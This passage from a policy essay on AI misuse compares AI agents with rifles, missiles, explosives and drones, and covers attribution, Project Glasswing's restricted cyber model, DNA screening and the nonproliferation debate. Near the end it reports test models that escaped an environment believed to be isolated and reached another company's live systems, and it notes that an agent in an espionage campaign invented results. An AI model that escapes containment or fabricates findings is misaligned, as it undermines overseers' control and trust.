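If an offender has a 20% chance of being identified, a 50% chance of being punished once identified, and a penalty of $500,000 (all invented values), the expected penalty is $50,000. An agent that halves the chance of identification cuts the expected penalty by $25,000, which would matter far more than a lower price per token.

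Attributing an attack means tracing it to an account and then tracing the account to a person. The first step is easier when the developer hosts the model, because the developer has a record of the conversation. Some offenders make the second step easy. One French-speaking suspect in the ShinyHunters cases exposed the address of a server used in the operation and registered a domain name that imitated the French national police.

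Other attackers break the link between an account and the person using it. Suspected ShinyHunters members stole AI access keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account records pointed to a victim. Investigators used to take sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an operation, but Anthropic says it is no longer a reliable one. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score.

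A downloaded model requires no account, so investigators have to rely on what they used before AI, such as traces on the victim's network, payments and informants.

An agent also makes a user's intent harder to establish. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working attack tool while experimenting with a programming agent. A court would want to know what the user asked for and what the agent did unprompted. The record of instructions would be the best evidence, but someone running a private copy of the agent can delete it.

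Even correctly identifying an attacker does not guarantee punishment. Police can arrest an extortionist for prosecution if he lives in, or travels to, a country that cooperates with the victim's police, but they cannot arrest a Russian intelligence officer who stays at home. Governments can impose financial sanctions on an operator they have identified without arresting him. Like arms embargoes, these sanctions depend on other countries to enforce them, and they have little effect on an operator with no money or business abroad.

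If victims could sue a developer for careless safeguards, the developer would have a reason to improve them even when nobody caught the offender. Liability is simplest to apply to hosted models, because one company controls the service throughout. For downloadable models, the original developer, the person who fine-tuned a copy and the person who used it may be strangers in different countries. Chan and colleagues list liability among the problems still to be investigated.

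The threat reports cannot show whether any of this deters people, because they count only operations that a company stopped.

### The adaptation buffer

Even if punishment is uncertain and access keeps spreading, defenders can use the time before a capability becomes widely available. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the best-known case for relying on that time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

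Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. Training the best model of the day costs more each year, so regulators can watch the few companies that can afford it. But a terrorist needs only a fixed capability, such as enough skill to attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

Toner explains why long-term denial fails by imagining that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

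The alternative is to build defences during the adaptation buffer, when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about coming threats, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery after a major attack. Suggestions for biology include vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as reducing the expected harm from a given level of spread.

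Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner therefore supports modest delays, and disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mostly about whether denial can last. Toner writes that some advocates of denial, when questioned, turn out to want only a year or two of delay.

The length of the buffer depends on how the capability spreads. Chan and colleagues calculated that if a model cost $100 million to train and that cost halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. Even at the rate estimated earlier, a 3.8-fold fall each year, it would take almost nine years. But if a company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the buffer is only as long as the open-weight lag.

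Toner concedes this may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, defences could prove hard to build, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. The argument also covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control.

### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic tried to use such a buffer deliberately. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

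Anthropic limited access to the model to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. On 2 June it announced about 150 more participants, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also stated that, as far as the company knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

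One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards passed certain requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Only vetted defenders received Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* gives the price of both as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

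General sale came 63 days after the restricted release, but the hacking ability stayed restricted as long as the filter held. The filter also shut out defenders who were not in the programme. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of these levels on Claude Opus 5.5, using 50 simulated attack tasks. Safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with defensive access. They blocked none for teams authorised to simulate attacks, who completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

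The buffer ends when attackers can get an equally capable model without working safeguards. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind on cyber capability, that would have happened in October or November 2026. If Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, matching it could take until well into 2027. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model had caught up with a successor to Fable 5 on general tests by early December.

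### Was the jump real?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) separates finding a flaw from *exploit development*, which means working out how to use the flaw to break in. An attacker needs both. The paper combines about 15 cyber tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

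The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws made public at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the project paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

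Epoch AI still thinks the model helps defenders in practice, because it raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better, which saves human time. If its assessment is right, the restriction mainly denied attackers the model's ability to exploit flaws, while defenders could have done much of the searching for flaws with models already on sale.

### Did defenders fix the flaws in time?

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. The Hacker News cites a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds from April to July. Both figures count flaws found rather than fixed. The best public record of fixes covers only the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself.

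Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reports that 75 (14%) of the 530 serious open-source flaws the company had disclosed to maintainers had been patched. Across all severities, 97 of 1,596 (6%) had been patched, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the low number odd and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

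Anthropic's reasons were that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that many are overloaded volunteers. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Later counts support the third reason most. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard had reached 421 fixes by early September, while its detailed ledger listed only 202. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by 2 November the ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings, to 37,966, but by only 15 fixes, to 217. Garrity works for VulnCheck, the security company that published the second article.

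The ledger makes the result look worse than it is. Most of the 37,966 findings were still waiting for a human to check them, so maintainers can't be blamed for leaving them unfixed. VulnCheck itself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software and don't appear in the ledger. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than the total number of fixes in the ledger.

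The difference seems to lie in who owns the code. Companies using a publicly available Claude model to repair their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects depend on volunteers, who also have to reject mistaken reports. By November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, accepted six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

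A fix also has to reach the people who use the software. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and Anthropic's threat report describes criminals racing to exploit flaws before users install the patch. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 credited flaws. That is encouraging, but it might mean that the flaws were hard to exploit, defenders were quick, or nobody noticed the other attacks. Whether the buffer was long enough will be clearer once attackers have unrestricted models of the same strength.

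### Screening DNA orders

A computer intrusion can take place entirely in software, but a biological attack needs physical materials. Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In *DNA-synthesis screening*, these companies compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The check is the same whether the buyer got advice from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

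Few lawful customers need the DNA of a dangerous pathogen, so screening DNA orders burdens far fewer people than Afghanistan's fertiliser ban did. Testing is another physical barrier. Chan and colleagues cite an argument that testing for a biological agent that can spread is orders of magnitude harder than making one.

American rules on screening grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Toner gives as a model for using the buffer. The resulting 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but other customers could still buy from companies that don't. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and that May told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to current law.

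Where screening is voluntary or covers only some buyers, a determined customer can look for a company that does not screen. European buyers of explosives precursors did the same when they turned to countries with looser rules.

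## What the weapons record predicts for AI agents

Screening DNA orders works only while buyers have nowhere else to go, and the same was true of most weapons controls. How easily buyers could go elsewhere depended largely on the weapon itself, such as how many people made it, how long it lasted and how many lawful customers it had. AI agents compare with the four kinds of weapon like this:

| Feature | Rifles | Portable missiles | Improvised explosives | Hobby drones | AI agents |
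|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Factories in many countries, plus workshops | Just over 20 states | Any group with the ingredients | Many, but one company has about 70% of the market | A few companies at the frontier; several more publish weights |
| Cost of a copy | $471 on average, 1986–2005 | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | From about $30; far more for vehicle bombs | A few hundred dollars for a one-way drone | Almost nothing |
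| Durability | Decades | Decades, but parts fail | One use | One flight to many | The file never wears out, but its knowledge ages |
| Need for resupply | Ammunition | A new missile for each shot | New ingredients for each bomb | Batteries, bombs, replacement drones | Computing power for every task |
| Lawful market | Armies, police, some civilians | Governments | Very large (farming, industry) | Large (photography, hobbies) | Very large (most office work) |
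| Skill required | Low | Moderate, less for new models | High to make | Low for one attack, high for a campaign | Falling, but still high for long, messy tasks |
| Ease of substitution | Easy if ammunition is available | Hard | Easy for experienced groups | Easy | Easy between models of similar ability |
| Visibility of use | High | High | Low until the bomb explodes | High; users often film attacks | Recorded if hosted; otherwise only the effects show |

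AI agents share at least one trait with most of the weapons. Their lawful market is as wide as fertiliser's, their users can switch suppliers as easily as drone buyers can, and the strongest models, like portable missiles, have few makers. None of the weapons is comparable to AI agents in copying or resupply.

### A free copy that costs money to run

Arming 100 fighters takes 100 rifles, whereas one downloaded model can serve any number of people. But each running agent takes up part of a machine. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the size of the open-weight model Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when compressed, the model fills the memory of at least 18 H100 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, a machine with 18 chips would cost $54 an hour. It could run several agents at once, but running ten times as many would take ten machines, however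 many copies of the file someone had.

A model therefore needs computing power roughly as a rifle needs ammunition. Computing power is harder to restrict, because running a model does not use up the chip, and the same chip serves many lawful customers. It is also cheap in small amounts. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 in early 2026. They also report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Those two governments could limit very large users, but they would struggle to notice someone spending £65.

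Hosted models also have an off switch, unlike any weapon in the table. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Lawful customers, including businesses and governments in allied countries, lost access without warning, while anyone running a downloaded model was unaffected.

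### Five predictions

The weapons cases and these differences support five predictions about the next two or three years. The percentages are judgements.

*Restricting one supplier will mostly move users to a comparable one.* Afghan bomb-makers replaced much of their fertiliser with potassium chlorate within about three years of the ban, and the Islamic State bought drone equipment from at least 16 suppliers. Changing AI models is easier than either, because agents from different companies accept the same plain-language instructions. Since the June order, lawful users also have a reason to keep an alternative ready, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments without their own frontier developers to hold open-weight models in reserve. The prediction has about an 85% chance of holding wherever a comparable model is available. It would be wrong if a leading company tightened its checks and,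 a year later, investigators of break-ins found no increase in offenders using other companies' models or downloaded ones.

*Downloadable models will probably soon match what only hosted models can do today.* Portable missiles stayed mostly in government hands for decades because each one had to be made in a factory. A model's abilities can spread through publication, theft, distillation or a rival's independent work. On the British and American test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It never gained full control of a target, while the strongest hosted models did so on an average of 20 flaws. There is about an 80% chance that a downloadable model will match that average by the end of 2027. The main reason for doubt is that Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, and either the American chip rule of November 2026 or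 a policy change in Beijing could delay or stop them.

*Expensive computing power will limit the number of victims more than the number of offenders.* In Liberia, ammunition shortages interrupted the fighting without disarming anyone. Suppose a swindler pays an agent's host 10 cents for each of 100,000 conversations, which bring in 15 cents each on average, while another offender pays $100 for a single attempt to break into a company. If the price of computing doubles, the swindler starts losing money, but the other offender pays only $100 more. This prediction has about a 65% chance of being right, less than the others, because no government has yet made computing power scarce for small users. It would be wrong if, during a lasting chip shortage, the number of separate offenders fell by as large a share as the number of victims.

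*Cheap agents will add far more to fraud and computer intrusion than to mass killing.* Drones were on sale for years before most armed groups attacked with them, and the groups that ran sustained campaigns had organisation, territory and often people to train them. Fraud and intrusion need much less of this, and an offender can see whether an attempt worked and try again. This prediction has about an 85% chance of being right. It would be wrong if investigators traced a mass killing to people with no relevant training and found that an agent had supplied the missing expertise. Mass killing could still be the greater danger even if the prediction is right. If cheap agents added a 1% yearly chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die.

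*Defences will improve fastest where the owner of a system can also repair it.* During Project Glasswing, companies repaired their own code while the volunteers who maintain open-source software fell far behind. Schools, hospitals and small public agencies often depend on software that they can neither inspect nor update quickly, so offenders will probably (about a 70% chance) turn to them as large technology companies become harder to attack. Insurgents in Afghanistan made a similar shift, increasingly attacking Afghan forces who travelled in ordinary pickup trucks instead of coalition troops in armoured vehicles. The prediction would be wrong if the rate of serious break-ins at hospitals and schools fell as fast over two years as the rate at large software companies.

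### Keep AI scarce, or prepare for its spread

The prediction about downloadable models is directly relevant to the main dispute over AI misuse. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang warn that if capable AI hackers and virologists spread widely, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. They want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and companies to guard model weights, build safeguards into models and check customers.

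They argue for nonproliferation, which means keeping a capability in few hands, because they think AI often favours the attacker and defenders may never catch up. If that is right, defenders cannot rely on better tools arriving later. Hendrycks told Lawfare that AI with biological expertise would be very dangerous in the hands of rogue actors but would interest a superpower less. A superpower would therefore give up little by agreeing to keep that ability scarce.

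Toner objects that the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling, so keeping it from people over the long term would require ever more intrusive controls. She considers chip controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but a realistic way to limit how many players can build the huge data centres that train frontier models.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that the main defences have to sit downstream of the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Their example is an offender who uses AI to trick an employee by email. Collecting public information, picking a target and writing a persuasive message are each harmless on their own, and a model that drafts the message has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters,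 browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation creates new dangers. If most products depend on a few permitted models, a flaw in one of them exposes every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread widely in the 2000s. And if a government relies on keeping powerful models scarce, one leak of model weights can undo the policy. They would rather make powerful AI widely available to defenders.

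In reply to both objections, Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution and present it as a way to buy time for defences. Toner supports modest delays for the same purpose, so they disagree with her mainly about how long a delay is feasible and how much intrusion it justifies.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also moved toward the opposing view. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and they call American chip controls a modest measure. They ask supporters of stronger measures where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, license every release or restrict where researchers can travel. The question is a good one, because a policy of denying access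 creates pressure for stricter rules when it begins to fail.

The strongest objection to adaptation comes partly from its supporters. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have done little to build resilience, which takes laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with a single order. This explains why restriction is tempting, but it also weakens their proposal, because time doesn't help defenders who have no staff or budget to use it, as the open-source volunteers found during Project Glasswing.

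Defenders may also be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to aim it at one part, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security. Suppose a company uses 1,000 programs and a thorough AI search of each costs $3,000. The company pays $3 million to search them all. If one program in 50 has a flaw worth exploiting, an attacker who picks programs at random has to search 50 on average and pays $150,000, a twentieth as much.

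But companies share software, so they can also share the cost of defending it. If 10,000 companies use the same 1,000 programs and split the bill, each pays $300. The attacker's cost stays at $150,000, though one flaw can now give access to many companies. This is why cooperative programmes such as Glasswing matter. They help most with popular software and least with a program that only one hospital uses.

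Narayanan and Kapoor cite history as evidence that defenders can recover. Tools that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more from the tools. They also admit that the early internet had problems, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

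For computer intrusion, the evidence so far favours adaptation. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the known AI-run campaigns exploited unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services, which organisations can fix without a frontier model. The case for adaptation is weaker in biology. A software company can release a fix within days, but a new vaccine may take a year or more while a released pathogen spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that controls on materials and equipment work whether or not the attacker has AI. That is true of each attempt, but officials designed those controls when few people had the necessary knowledge. If agents greatly increase the number of attempts, a control that stops 99 in 100 may no longer be enough.

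A third group of specialists would change what developers pay instead of who gets access. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that inspections modelled on nuclear ones are inadequate now that cheap models run on private machines. They propose a global tax that rises with a model's potential to help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Developers could offset the tax by, for example, building tools for nuclear inspectors. Pan and Cheng concede that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to price it exactly. The tax would also be hard to collect from a developer that gives its model away, and a group that copied the model file would pay nothing.

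### Will the lack of skill keep harm down?

Others doubt that access to a model is the main obstacle. Kempkey and colleagues argue that fighters in a war zone learn how to use a weapon under real conditions, evade countermeasures and fit new tools into their tactics, and that openly available AI cannot pass on this practical knowledge. If they are right, supporters of nonproliferation overrate how much a stolen or downloaded model would help a newcomer, and supporters of adaptation risk spending money on defenses against attacks that few people could carry out.

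Failed programmes give this view some support. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and the will to kill, yet its attempt at a biological attack harmed nobody, largely because its members were working with a harmless strain. But supporters of nonproliferation can cite the same case, because an expert adviser would have noticed the mistake and AI makes expert advice cheaper.

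Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of drone attacks by Mexican cartels: five in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. They note that this growth came before the reports of cartel members training in Ukraine, so it cannot be evidence that the training caused it. But the growth does show that a shortage of skill can end quickly, because attacks rose about 20-fold in a year once a few groups had learned the method.

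The evidence on AI agents is also mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of the simulated company attack as the best one from 18 months earlier, but no public model finished it. The models did badly when they had to manage several processes at once, and their attacks were fairly easy to detect. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and the agent invented some results, so human operators had to check its findings.

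Some skills are therefore becoming easier to obtain much faster than others. Agents do well at tasks that people have documented and a machine can check, such as finding a software flaw. They help less with handling materials, recruiting people or keeping a plot secret. Kempkey and colleagues don't treat skill as a permanent barrier. They expect AI-assisted planning to make attacks more frequent and more successful, and they see more severe attacks as a realistic possibility.

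### Is cryptography a better precedent?

Choussat argues that AI resembles cryptography, the science of secret codes, more than it resembles nuclear weapons. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already noted that AI and cryptography both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms, have many lawful uses and can protect as well as harm. It said the default controls on AI would probably resemble those that governments had applied to cryptography.

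Those controls worked while cryptography required expensive equipment. The US Navy paid about $50,000 in 1943 for each of its codebreaking machines, roughly $1 million today, and later researchers needed mainframe computers that cost millions. The American government could supervise the few organisations that had them. Once home computers could run strong encryption, the government tried to restrict exports, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and the government's own decisions eventually reversed these restrictions. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Choussat expects more efficient algorithms to undermine controls on AI in the same way, by making dangerous models cheap to train even if no company releases one.

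Cryptography is a better guide than weapons to how software escapes control. Published algorithms and published models both stay available however many copies a government removes. But an ordinary home computer could run strong encryption by the 1990s, while Kimi K3 needs at least 18 data-centre chips. The need for computing power may therefore limit heavy use of AI for longer than it limited encryption.

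The encryption precedent is a much poorer guide to harm. Encryption mainly protects its users, and when the controls on it failed, people gained secure online banking and shopping. Choussat makes this point too, and adds that the same failure would have been a disaster for national security if computers had become better at breaking codes than at making them. Weapons show more about what people do with a cheap means of attack, because rifles, bombs and drones all reached groups that wanted to hurt people.

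Neither precedent covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing with reduced safeguards had got out of an environment it believed was isolated and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because the models were doing what their testers had asked and the testers had failed to enforce any limits. Unlike a badly guarded rifle, which does nothing until someone picks it up, a badly contained agent can do damage that no person intended, and counting hostile users would not reveal that risk.

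### The missing cases

Rifles, improvised explosives and hobby drones are famous partly because they spread. Portable missiles are the only one of the four weapons that stayed mostly in government hands. A weapon that never leaves army depots has no black-market price, no victims and no captured examples, so researchers have little to count. Suppose governments tried to control 20 dangerous technologies and succeeded with ten. If researchers studied eight of the failures and two of the successes, controls would seem to work 20% of the time instead of 50%.

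Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because people feared them enough to study them closely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding commitments on AI that inspectors can verify. That choice has the opposite bias because it starts from the most ambitious controls states have built. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers also study the first years after the discovery of fission, when governments seriously considered radical plans for international control. Most of the plans failed, but they showed that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible.

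Whether nuclear weapons are a fair comparison depends on what made it possible to control them. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the need for enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, and note that control still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes a similar bottleneck in current AI policy, which assumes that dangerous models need large data centres that regulators can find. That assumption holds for training frontier models but fails for small or compressed models, training spread over many sites, and weights that anyone can download.

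Dumbacher's comparison of physical weapons with information technologies suggests that AI belongs with the information technologies, for which she finds only informal cooperation. The radio spectrum, which is on her list, is a partial exception. The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, bind its members as a treaty, and states mostly follow them because interference between transmitters hurts everyone. Governments might likewise agree on binding rules for AI in areas where they all expect to be victims, and Hendrycks's remark about biology suggests that it might be one.

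Some critics reject comparisons between AI and earlier technologies altogether. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor cannot conclude that AI belongs with past technologies just because its effects arrive gradually. The same objection applies to arguments from rifles. If AI systems come to plan, recruit and act without people, the need for skill and organisation that limited armed groups would no longer limit misuse, and the prediction that killing will lag behind fraud would fail first. The prediction about substitution would be less affected, because it depends on how many suppliers offer a similar product, not on whether people or AI systems do the work.
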